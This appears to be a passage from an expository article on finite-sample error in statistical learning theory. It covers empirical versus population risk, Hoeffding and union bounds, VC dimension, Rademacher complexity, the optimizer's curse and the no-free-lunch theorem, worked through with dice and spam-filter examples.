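# Finite-sample error as a gap between the intended and the empirical training distribution

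## The intended distribution and the sample that stands in for it

Finite-sample error is the difference between a quantity computed on a learning system's training examples and the same quantity computed on the source of those examples, when the difference arises only because the examples are limited in number. For example, a spam filter is meant to sort all the mail its users will ever receive, but its engineers train it on the mail they have. Even if that mail is a random sample of all the mail, some words will appear in its spam slightly more often than they do in spam overall, and others slightly less often. A training procedure that searches for any difference between spam and other mail will pick up some of these accidents along with the real patterns. Statistical learning theory is the branch of statistics that studies how large finite-sample error can be and how much of it training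 turns into mistakes.

Rolling a fair die shows the effect. In 60 rolls, the expected count for each face is ten, but all six faces very rarely come up exactly ten times. An ordinary result would be 14 ones, 7 twos, 9 threes, 12 fours, 11 fives and 7 sixes. Total variation distance measures how far these frequencies lie from the true ones. It is the number of rolls by which the over-represented faces exceed their expected counts (four ones, two fours and one five, so seven in all) divided by 60, or 0.117. Over many repetitions of the 60 rolls, the distance averages 0.114. With 6,000 rolls of the same die, it averages 0.0115, about a tenth as much with a hundred times as many rolls, because errors of this kind shrink with the square root of the number of rolls.

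### Risk on the source and risk on the sample

The intended distribution, P, is the one on which the trained system ought to do well, and here the training data come from it too. The empirical distribution, P̂, puts weight 1/n on each of the n training examples. An example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct answer. A predictor f turns x into a guess, and a loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores the guess; in plain classification the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Every predictor then has two averages:

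Population risk: R(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Empirical risk: R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Computing R(f) requires knowing P, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) instead chooses the predictor with the lowest R̂(f), which can be computed from the data alone. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents ERM as a practical strategy, used in the hope of approximately minimizing the population risk.

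The generalization gap, R(f) − R̂(f), is the difference between the trained predictor's risk on the intended distribution and its risk on the sample. Excess risk is R(f) minus the lowest attainable population risk, so it compares the trained predictor with the best one on the intended distribution. The gap can be positive when excess risk is zero, as in a betting game on the die. A ticket on a set of faces costs its fair price, one sixth per face, and pays 1 if the die lands in the set, so every ticket earns nothing on average. A gambler who applies ERM to the 60 rolls above will buy the ticket on one, four and five. It would have won 37 times out of 60 at a price of one half, for an apparent profit of 0.117 per roll. His true expected profit is zero, so his generalization gap is 0.117, which equals the total variation distance between the two distributions. His excess risk is zero because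 no other ticket has a higher expected profit.

Suppose each ticket now carries a fee of 0.05 and the gambler can stay out for free. The same ticket still seems to earn 0.067, so he buys it and loses 0.05 a roll on average. The generalization gap is unchanged, but the excess risk rises from 0 to 0.05, because staying out is now the better option and chance variation in the sample led him to pass it up.

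### One predictor fixed in advance, and one picked afterwards

For a predictor that somebody wrote down before looking at the data, empirical risk is a good guide, and Hoeffding's inequality says how good. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the examples are independent draws from P, then

Pr(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

If we set the right-hand side equal to δ, the probability of failure we will accept, and solve, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ the two risks differ by less than √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For δ = 0.05, this bound is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.4 with 10,000. It does not depend on the complexity of the predictor, the number of input features, or the shape of P.

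The inequality does require that f be chosen before the sample is drawn. The losses on the n examples are then n independent draws of a quantity whose mean is R(f), and their chance deviations mostly cancel. Once the choice of f depends on the sample, this argument no longer applies. In an extreme case, the labels are coin flips, so every predictor has a population risk of one half, and no input ever occurs twice. A predictor that memorizes the training set, returns the stored label for each training input and answers "no" to everything else has an empirical risk of zero. Its generalization gap is 50 points at every sample size, where the inequality would have allowed 4.3.

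The inequality still holds. For any single predictor, at most 5 per cent of the possible samples are misleading by more than the stated margin. But the misleading samples differ from predictor to predictor, so a procedure that looks at the sample first can always pick a predictor for which that sample is misleading. The die example shows a milder form of this. A ticket on one, two and three, bought before the rolls, shows an apparent profit or loss that averages 0.051 in absolute value and zero when gains and losses cancel. The best-looking ticket bought after the rolls shows an apparent profit that averages 0.114 and is never negative.

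There are two ways to repair the guarantee. One is to test the finished predictor on examples from P that training did not use, since Hoeffding's inequality holds for that test. The other is to prove uniform convergence, which means that R̂ and R are close simultaneously for every predictor in the hypothesis class H, the set from which training chooses. The classical tools for proving this are the union bound and VC theory.

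### Where excess risk comes from

Not all of a system's excess risk comes from the smallness of its sample. Write R\* for the lowest population risk that any predictor at all could reach, f_H for the best predictor in H, f̂ for the one that ERM would select, and f_out for the one that the training run in fact returned. Adding and subtracting the middle terms gives an identity:

R(f_out) − R\* = [R(f_H) − R\*] + [R(f̂) − R(f_H)] + [R(f_out) − R(f̂)]

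The brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. Suppose no filter can get below 5% error because some messages are ambiguous. Suppose also that the best linear filter has 8% error, the linear filter with the fewest mistakes on the training set has 11%, and the optimizer stops at one with 12%. The excess of 7 points is then 3 of approximation, 3 of estimation and 1 of optimization. Only the estimation error comes from having too few examples. A richer class lowers the approximation error and, other things equal, raises the estimation error. Longer training changes the optimization error. This error can be negative, because an optimizer that stops early sometimes finds a better predictor than f̂, and people use early stopping for that reason.

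The estimation error splits once more, and the split shows where the difficulty sits:

R(f̂) − R(f_H) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f_H)] + [R̂(f_H) − R(f_H)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because f̂ has the lowest empirical risk in the class. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the last bracket, because f_H depends on P and H but not on the sample. It does not directly bound the first bracket, the generalization gap R(f̂) − R̂(f̂), because f̂ was chosen by ERM using the sample. If uniform convergence holds with margin ε, then neither of the outer brackets exceeds ε, and the estimation error is at most 2ε.

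### How far the sample is from its source

Total variation was a sensible measure of the distance between P̂ and P for the die, but it is useless for continuous data. If we draw 100 numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, P̂ gives the set of those 100 points probability 1, while P gives it probability 0. The total variation distance is therefore 1, its maximum, and it will still be 1 after a million draws.

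The trouble is that total variation compares the two distributions on every set whatever, including sets that nobody would think of until they had seen the sample. Probability theory has a family of distances, the integral probability metrics, which make the range of comparisons explicit. One picks a class F of functions and takes

d_F(P̂, P) = sup over f in F of |E_P̂ f − E_P f|,

where sup, the supremum, is the largest value that the difference reaches or approaches. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) gives the plain reading: it is the largest difference in expectation that one can find by observing the two distributions through a function from the class.

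If F holds all functions with values between 0 and 1, the result is total variation. (Some texts, among them Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, let the values run from −1 to 1, which doubles every figure.) If F holds the Lipschitz functions, here those whose value never changes by more than the distance between the two points, the result is the Wasserstein-1 distance. It equals the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn P̂ into P, and engineers call it the earth mover's distance. If F holds only the indicators of half-lines, functions that are 1 up to some threshold and 0 beyond it, the result is the Kolmogorov distance. For numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, large-sample formulas give these averages:

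| Functions compared | Distance | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with values in [0, 1] | Total variation | 1 | 1 |
| Half-line indicators | Kolmogorov | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Lipschitz functions | Wasserstein-1 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

The same sample is therefore either as far from its source as possible or quite close to it, depending on what one compares. The Wasserstein figures are for one dimension, and the distance shrinks much more slowly in many dimensions. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) describes a trade-off in which a class of functions has to be rich enough to tell different distributions apart, but a larger class makes the distance harder to estimate from samples. One popular compromise, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses smooth functions built from a similarity measure called a kernel. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that with a bounded kernel its estimation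 error falls as 1/√n in any dimension, and *A Class of Dimension-free Metrics for the Convergence of Empirical Measures* (2021) treats other classes whose rate does not depend on dimension.

For a learning system, the natural choice of F is the set of losses of its own hypothesis class, with one function ℓ(f(x), y) for each f in H. The distance is then the largest value of |R̂(f) − R(f)| over the class, which is the margin ε of uniform convergence that learning theory bounds. This distance also explains the memorizing predictor above. If a class contains a memorizer for every possible sample, the distance stays large no matter how many examples are drawn. The distance therefore depends on which predictors training could have chosen, as well as on n.

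### A theory of two domains applied to one

A theory built for changed distributions makes a useful check on all this, because one can ask what remains of it when nothing has changed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn in a source domain S and work in a target domain T, such as a filter trained on some users' mail and then given to a new user. They rejected total variation for both of the reasons just met: nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences on sets where no hypothesis in the class could go wrong. Their replacement, the HΔH-divergence, looks only at the sets on which two hypotheses from H disagree. It is twice the largest difference between the domains in the probability of such a disagreement. Their bound on the target error ε_T of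 any hypothesis h reads, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂(U_S, U_T) + 4√((2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ))/m′) + λ.

Here d̂ is the divergence measured between two unlabeled samples, U_S and U_T, of m′ inputs each. The VC dimension of H, written d, is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. The square-root term allows for sampling error in d̂. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single hypothesis in H achieves.

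When S and T are the same distribution, the true divergence is zero, but the measured one generally is not, because two samples from one source differ by chance. Ben-David and colleagues compute d̂ by finding the classifier that best tells source inputs from target inputs, and a rich enough class will contain one that separates any two samples perfectly. The measured divergence then takes its maximum value of 2 even though the domains are identical. The λ term also remains, equal to twice the error of the best hypothesis in the class. Since ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are equal, the inequality reduces to the trivial statement that this error is no larger than itself plus a nonnegative quantity.

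A later theorem in the same paper is more informative, because it starts from empirical error. It concerns a learner who minimizes a weighted mix of the errors on source and target examples. Put all the weight on m labeled target examples, and both the divergence and λ drop out. What remains is

ε(ĥ) ≤ ε(h\*) + 4√((2d ln(2(m + 1)) + 2 ln(8/δ))/m),

with ĥ the empirical minimizer and h\* the best hypothesis in H. This is an ordinary learning bound: the estimation error is at most a term that depends on the sample size and the richness of the class. The approximation error sits inside ε(h\*), where no amount of data will touch it.

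The paper's experiments used linear classifiers on 1,600 word features, with a VC dimension of 1,601, and 1,600 labeled reviews for each type of product. At δ = 0.05, the remaining term is about 16. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing beyond what is known without data. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take close to 100 million reviews. Ben-David and colleagues say they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers. They used the theory for the shape of its curves, and the measured error followed that shape.

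### Whether this is a distribution shift

Writers disagree on whether to call the difference between P̂ and P a "distribution shift". In the standard usage it is not one, so a die that gives 14 ones in 60 rolls has not shifted. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define a shift as a difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in the source and target domains. They sort shifts by cause into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift. They discuss empirical risk separately, as an approximation to the source risk that is needed because the full population is unavailable. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, likewise speak of "no shift" whenever the training and test populations are equal, while noting that a limited sample may lie in different regions of the space from its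 source.

Separating finite-sample error from distribution shift mainly helps with diagnosis. *RealStats* (2026), a method for detecting fake images by comparing them with a reference set of real ones, lists finite sampling and distributional shift as separate reasons why its calibration can fail. A modestly larger or more varied reference set often mitigates the sampling problem, but a shift can persist however large the set is. The two also call for different measurements. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) defines its "shift gap" as accuracy on the test domain minus accuracy on the training domain, both measured on examples not used in training. If a classifier scores 98% on its training examples, 91% on new examples from the same source and 84% on the target, the generalization gap and the shift gap are each 7 points in size. Comparing only 98 with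 84 would not show which to work on.

Theorists who want to study shift alone sometimes assume away the sampling problem. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025), for example, assumes infinitely many training samples. With real data, the problem tends to remain. In one of its checks, *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) had to exclude every shift with fewer than 500 test samples, a little over a fifth of the shifts, because the finite-sample term outweighed the other terms. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) measures shift between populations with a variant of the Wasserstein distance. It needed a corrected estimator because the usual one counts sampling noise as shift, and so overstates the shift in high dimensions.

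*Study on the Impact of Partition-Induced Dataset Shift on k-fold Cross-Validation* (Moreno-Torres, Sáez and Herrera, 2012) is one example of the wider usage in the literature. In k-fold cross-validation, one cuts a dataset into k parts and tests on each part a classifier trained on the others. All the parts come from one dataset, but their inputs differ, and the paper calls this difference covariate shift. It compares four ways of cutting the data, using nine classifiers on 27 datasets, and concludes that the amount of shift depends on the method and that a poor cut makes a single performance estimate less reliable. One of the four methods deliberately puts neighbouring examples together as a stress test. The ordinary method assigns the examples of each class to the parts at random, so what the paper calls shift is, in that case, finite-sample error.

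Finite-sample error is naturally described as a distance between distributions, since the empirical distribution P̂ differs from the intended distribution P and the optimizer has only P̂ to work with. A method can guard against this difference whatever its cause. Distributionally robust optimization, surveyed by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), replaces the single distribution with an ambiguity set of plausible ones and seeks the decision that does best under the worst of them. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) applies this approach to sampling error alone. It calls the difference between the true distribution and its estimate from finite data a "distributional mismatch" and guards against it with a Wasserstein ball around the estimate. The same ball would also guard against a real change in the source of the data.

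Under the distance view, sampling noise can also stand in for distribution shift. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) draws small subsamples from a training set and treats them as synthetic shifted environments. It supports this with a proposition that, after grouping the data into bins, enough subsamples of a suitable size will very probably include one close to the test distribution. The subsamples have to be small because larger ones are much less likely to differ from the training set by that much. For example, ten rolls of a fair die have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching the exact proportions of a loaded die that lands on one 50% of the time and on each other face 10% of the time. With sixty rolls, the chance is about three in a trillion.

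But treating the two as the same thing hides a difference that matters for training. When the source changes, the new distribution does not depend on the predictor's training sample. P̂ is that sample, and the predictor was fitted to its accidents, which is why a classifier can do well on P̂ and badly on P even when the two are close by most measures. The size of the safeguard differs as well. For independent draws, theory can say how large a ball around P̂ will probably contain P, and the ball shrinks as n grows. For a change of source no such calculation exists without further assumptions. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) makes the point with an identity that has room for both. If the target is P but the n data points come from a perturbed distribution P′, with P′ₙ as its empirical version, then the error in any estimated quantity θ is

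θ(P′ₙ) − θ(P) = [θ(P′ₙ) − θ(P′)] + [θ(P′) − θ(P)].

The left bracket is sampling uncertainty and the right bracket is distributional uncertainty. According to the paper, nobody can quantify distributional uncertainty without some restriction on how the perturbation arises. A related paper, *Calibrated inference* (2022), restricts it by modelling the perturbation as random too, so that a single analysis can account for both kinds of uncertainty.

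The standard usage is better for most purposes, most clearly when reducing one of the two errors increases the other. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates a distribution that changes over time from its r most recent samples. A larger r lowers the statistical error but raises the drift error by including older data. The algorithm therefore has to choose r by weighing one error against the other, which it could not do with a single number for the distance between the sample and the current distribution.

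## Choosing the best of many classifiers

Suppose 1,000 classifiers answer yes or no by flipping a coin, independently of the labels, and we score them all on the same 100 labeled examples. On the intended distribution, each is wrong half the time. On the 100 examples, their error counts vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. Nearly three quarters of them make between 45 and 55 errors, about 28 make 40 or fewer, and the best one makes about 34 on average. ERM selects the best one. Its empirical risk is about 34% and its population risk is 50%, so its generalization gap is about 16 points.

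Each classifier's score is unbiased on its own, but taking the lowest of the 1,000 scores introduces a bias. A coin-flipping classifier picked in advance has only about 1 chance in 1,100 of making 34 errors or fewer on 100 examples, but the probability that at least one of the 1,000 does so well is 59%. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 10 coin-flippers makes about 42 errors, the best of 100 about 37.5, and the best of a million about 26. The bias shrinks with more examples. On 10,000 examples, the best of the 1,000 has an error rate of about 48.4%.

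*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) tracks how the bias builds up. It treats the running scores of several equally good models as random walks and writes the leader's expected surplus as a sum of nonnegative premiums, one for each new example. A premium arises because another model may overtake the leader, and the surplus is always measured for whichever model is ahead. After 10 examples, the leader among the 1,000 coin-flippers has on average 4.6 more right answers than the expected 5, and there is a 62% chance that at least one coin-flipper has made no mistakes. After 100 examples, the surplus is about 16. It grows roughly with the square root of n, so it shrinks as a share of n.

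So far selection has done no harm, because all the candidates are equally bad. Suppose we add one useful classifier with a true error of 40%. On 100 examples it will typically make about 40 errors, and the luckiest coin-flipper will usually make fewer. ERM picks the useful classifier only about one time in eight. Otherwise it returns a coin-flipper, with an excess risk of 10 percentage points. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. A large field is more likely to include good archers, but if it also includes many poor ones, one of them will probably make a lucky shot. With 1,000 examples, ERM picks the useful classifier more than 99 times in 100.

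### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know the same effect from choosing among projects or investments. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that somebody who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in one line for values, and the same line works for errors, with f̂ the classifier that ERM selects and f_H the best one in the class:

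R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) ≥ R(f_H) − R̂(f̂) ≥ R(f_H) − R̂(f_H).

The left inequality holds because f_H has the lowest population risk, and the right one because f̂ has the lowest empirical risk. Since f_H does not depend on the sample, the last difference has mean zero. The expected generalization gap of ERM is therefore nonnegative for any class and distribution.

The expected disappointment depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. For equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, Ben-Haim reprints Smith and Winkler's figures of 0.85 standard deviations with 3 options, 1.03 with 4 and 1.54 with 10. If the options differ, the best one is chosen more often and the disappointment falls, but less quickly than the 2006 paper reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation. For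 three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported, and the best option is chosen only 73% of the time.

Correlation between the estimates usually reduces this bias. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is as likely to be high as low. If the estimates are independent, at least one is high 75% of the time, so the winner tends to look too good. If they are always high or low together, both are high half the time, and choosing between them adds no bias. Likewise, if the 1,000 candidate classifiers were really 10 coin-flippers with 100 copies each, the best score would be about 42%, the same as for 10 candidates. Seldin therefore refers to the "richness" of the set of candidates rather than their number.

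Smith and Winkler themselves propose a Bayesian remedy, which is to combine each estimate with a prior opinion about how good the options are likely to be, and to choose using the combined figure. Suppose we believe beforehand that the classifiers' true errors are spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The measurement has a standard deviation of 5 points, so only 4/(4 + 25), or 14%, of an observed advantage over 50% should count, and a score of 34% becomes an expected error of about 47.8%. This removes the bias if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects that the probabilities have to come from somewhere. Researchers in statistical learning theory mostly look instead for a margin that holds for any distribution.

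### A margin that covers every candidate

For one classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a misleading sample, one on which the two risks differ by ε or more, at no more than 2 exp(−2nε²). With N classifiers there are N sets of misleading samples. In the worst case they do not overlap, and then their probabilities add up. This is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Hence

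Pr(some f in H has |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2N exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving gives the margin

ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)).

With N = 1,000, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 23 points. A single classifier would need 13.6 points, and a million would need 30. N appears only inside a logarithm and under a square root, so a thousandfold increase in the number of candidates less than doubles the margin. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the union bound as a tool for turning the law of large numbers for individual functions into a uniform law over finitely many functions, which is uniform convergence.

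For the coin-flippers, the union bound's margin is not much wider than necessary, because they err independently. In about 97% of samples, none of their 1,000 scores is more than 20 points from 50%. For 1,000 near-copies of one classifier, the bound would still give a margin of 23 points, though 13.6 would be nearly enough.

Uniform convergence with margin ε also limits ERM's excess risk over the best candidate to 2ε. In the worst case, the selected classifier's empirical error is ε below its true error, and the best classifier's is ε above. With 100 examples, this guarantees only that ERM comes within 46 points of the best candidate, which is consistent with ERM usually missing the useful classifier. The union bound requires 2,120 examples to guarantee an excess risk below 10 points, and therefore to find the 40% classifier among the coin-flippers with 95% confidence, although 1,000 are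 in fact plenty.

### Infinitely many classifiers

Most classes used in practice are infinite. A filter that calls a message spam when some score x is below a threshold a has one candidate for every real number a, so N is infinite and the union bound gives no finite margin. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) point out in *Understanding Machine Learning* that a computer storing a in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴ thresholds, which makes N finite. With 10,000 examples, the margin is then 4.9 points. They also note that this margin depends on how the computer stores numbers.

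A better approach is to count the different labelings that the thresholds produce on the sample. The n scores divide the line into at most n + 1 intervals, and all thresholds in the same interval label the examples identically. The infinite class therefore produces at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible labelings. With 100 points, that is at most 101 out of about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

We cannot apply the union bound with N = n + 1. Two thresholds that agree on the whole sample can still have different population risks, and the n + 1 representatives depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, removed the population risk from the problem by an argument known as symmetrization. It uses a hypothetical second sample of n examples from P, now often called a ghost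 sample.

1. Suppose some classifier's empirical risk is off by more than ε. Its score on the ghost sample will be within ε/2 of its population risk at least half the time, provided that n is at least 2/ε². When it is, the two scores differ by at least ε/2. So the probability of a misleading sample is at most twice the probability that some classifier's scores on the two samples differ by ε/2 or more.
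2. That event involves only 2n points. On those points the class produces a limited number of labelings, and classifiers with the same labeling have the same two scores.
3. Since all 2n examples come independently from P, every way of dividing them into two halves is equally likely. For one fixed labeling, a random division makes the two scores differ by ε/2 or more with probability at most 2 exp(−ε²n/8).
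4. The union bound over the labelings now applies, because the 2n points are fixed before the random division.

Write τ(n) for the growth function, the largest number of labelings that the class can produce on any n points. Then

Pr(some f in H has |R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 4 τ(2n) exp(−ε²n/8).

For thresholds, τ(2n) = 2n + 1, and the probability goes to zero as n grows. This proves uniform convergence for an infinite class. It also yields Glivenko's theorem, a classical result that the proportion of the sample below a converges to the true probability for all a at once.

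The 1971 bound, however, is a poor numerical guarantee. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, its margin for thresholds is 10.7 points, more than twice what the 64-bit trick gives. The Kolmogorov distance, which compares the same half-lines, averages only 0.9 points at that sample size. Later proofs improve on the bound's loose constants. The growth function is useful mainly for identifying which infinite classes a learner can handle at all.

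Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that either τ(n) = 2ⁿ for every n, or τ(n) is at most nᵏ + 1, where k is the first sample size at which the class fails to produce every labeling. If τ(n) is polynomially bounded, the exponential factor in the bound eventually outweighs it, and the margin shrinks to zero as n grows. Otherwise, the bound never becomes informative.

### VC dimension and Sauer's lemma

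A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, so the VC dimension d is the size of the largest shattered set, and k in the result above is d + 1. For thresholds d = 1. A threshold can give a single point either label, but with two points it can never call the higher one spam and the lower one legitimate. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David work out several other cases:

| Class | VC dimension | A labeling it cannot produce |
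|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | Of two points, only the higher one positive |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | Of three points, the outer two positive and the middle one negative |
| Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes | 4 | Of five points, the four outermost positive and the remaining one negative |
| Sign patterns of a sine wave of adjustable frequency | Infinite | None, for suitably placed points |

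In the first three rows, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters. This is not true in general, because the sine wave has only one parameter, its frequency, but can shatter suitably placed sets of any size. A finite class of N classifiers has a VC dimension d of at most log₂ N, because shattering d points requires 2ᵈ different classifiers. The 1,000 coin-flippers can therefore shatter at most 9 points.

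Sauer's lemma turns d into a limit on the growth function:

τ(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d), which is at most (en/d)ᵈ when n > d + 1.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n, so the sum counts the subsets with at most d points. It limits the number of labelings because a class never produces more labelings of a set of points than there are subsets that it shatters (including the empty subset), and none of these subsets has more than d points. The proof removes one point at a time. The number of labelings of n points equals the number of labelings of the remaining n − 1 points, plus one for each labeling of those n − 1 points that the class can complete with either answer on the removed point. The extra labelings correspond to shattered subsets that include the removed point. Thresholds reach the limit exactly, because they shatter the empty set and each of the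 n single points, and they produce n + 1 labelings. For rectangles and 100 points, the limit is about 4.1 million labelings.

Several people working in combinatorics, logic and statistics found the lemma independently in the early 1970s. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David repeat a story that one of them, Micha Perles, later forgot he had proved it and proved it again.

### Fitting random signs

The VC dimension takes no account of the distribution. It is the same whether the inputs are spread out or clustered, and whether the class uses its flexibility on them or not. Rademacher complexity measures the flexibility on the actual source of the data. Draw n examples, flip a fair coin for each to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, and see how well the class can follow the signs:

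ℜₙ = E[ sup over f in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ].

The signs are pure noise, so a class that can fit them closely can also fit chance patterns in a training sample. For yes-or-no classifiers with an error loss of 0 or 1, suppose we replace the labels with coin flips and choose the classifier that matches them best. Then 2ℜₙ is the average of the fraction it gets right minus the fraction it gets wrong.

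The coin-flipping example is equivalent to this experiment, because it doesn't matter whether the guesses or the labels are random. The best of the 1,000 classifiers gets 66% right and 34% wrong, so 2ℜₙ is about 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. It is 1 for a class that can fit any labeling of the sample and 0 for a class with one member, because a classifier chosen beforehand matches half the coin flips on average.

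*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves the theorem that connects this quantity to the generalization gap. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2ℜₙ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The proof bounds the largest gap between the two risks over the class. Changing one example changes that gap by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality, which is related to Hoeffding's, shows that the gap is close to its average with high probability. This step produces the square-root term. To bound the average, the proof uses a ghost sample again. Swapping an example with its ghost doesn't change any probabilities, so we can multiply each difference by a random sign. Separating the two samples then gives two terms, each equal to ℜₙ.

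For the 1,000 coin-flippers, the theorem gives a margin of 45 points and the union bound gives 23, so the theorem's margin is not always the smaller one. The theorem does better when the candidates are alike. With 1,000 identical copies, ℜₙ is zero and the theorem's margin falls to 12 points.

Sauer's lemma also gives an upper limit on Rademacher complexity in terms of VC dimension. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) derives this limit and notes that it is vacuous unless the VC dimension is below n/(2 ln n), where n is the number of examples. For 1,600 examples, that threshold is about 108, while Ben-David and colleagues' linear classifiers have a VC dimension of 1,601.

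### How many examples, with and without label noise

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the central theorem of the field as a relation between four quantities: VC dimension, sample size, accuracy and confidence. For an excess risk of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of examples needed in the worst case is, up to constant factors,

n ≈ (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

Halving the permitted excess risk therefore takes four times as many examples. If the labels contain no noise and some classifier in the class is perfect, far fewer examples are enough. The number needed lies between (d + ln(1/δ))/ε and (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, again up to constants, so halving ε only slightly more than doubles it.

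Suppose a finite class of N classifiers includes a perfect one. Any candidate that makes a mistake can then be eliminated. A candidate whose true error exceeds ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). By the union bound, ln(N/δ)/ε examples are enough to eliminate all such candidates with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that takes 991 examples. If the labels are noisy, even the best classifier makes mistakes, so one has to compare error rates instead. The union bound then requires about 212,000 examples to choose a classifier whose error is within one percentage point of the best.

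Thresholds are an example of an infinite class in the noise-free case. Suppose the true cut-off is a\*, with a stretch on each side that contains a share ε of the inputs. If each stretch contains at least one training example, any threshold that fits the data lies in one of the two stretches, so its error is at most ε. With n examples, the probability that either stretch is empty is at most 2 exp(−εn), so ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep that probability to at most δ. For the figures just used, this is 369 examples.

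Between these extremes, the margin depends on how much noise there is. The score of a classifier that is nearly always right varies less from sample to sample than the score of one that guesses at random. Bernstein's inequality, which Seldin presents alongside Hoeffding's, takes the variance of the losses into account. For one fixed classifier with a true error of 1%, scored on 10,000 examples at δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's one-sided margin is 1.2 percentage points and Bernstein's is 0.25. When the variance is close to zero, Bernstein's margin shrinks like 1/n rather than 1/√n.

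### No free lunch

All these guarantees require a class limited in advance. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that some such limit is unavoidable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version for yes-or-no questions. For any learning algorithm and any sample size n below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some function makes no errors, yet with probability at least 1/7 over the sample the algorithm returns a predictor with an error of 1/8 or more.

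The proof uses 2n equally likely inputs and considers all 2²ⁿ ways of labeling them. A sample of n examples covers at most half of the inputs. For any input outside the sample, the labelings can be grouped into pairs that differ only on that input. The algorithm receives the same training data under both labelings in a pair and gives the same answer, so it is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labelings, its error is therefore one half on the unseen inputs and at least 1/4 overall. So for some labeling, its average error over random samples is at least 1/4. Since the error never exceeds 1, it must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, as the theorem states.

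With 200 inputs and 100 random draws, repeats are common, so the sample misses about 121 inputs. The best possible algorithm then has an average error of 30% over all labelings. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2026) has since formalized the proof so that a computer can check every step.

The argument needs only a set of 2n points that the class shatters. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters such a set for every n, so no algorithm can learn it from a number of examples fixed in advance. The symmetrization argument shows that if the VC dimension is finite, ERM works with enough examples, whatever the distribution. A class of yes-or-no classifiers is therefore learnable with such a guarantee exactly when its VC dimension is finite. This criterion does not carry over to every kind of learning problem, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention problems that are learnable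 even though uniform convergence fails.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds without assumptions, but an algorithm may still do well on the tasks people give it. In the theorem, an opponent picks the bad distribution after seeing the algorithm, and the labels have no pattern that connects one input to another. Mail does not come from such a distribution.

### Sharing the failure probability unequally

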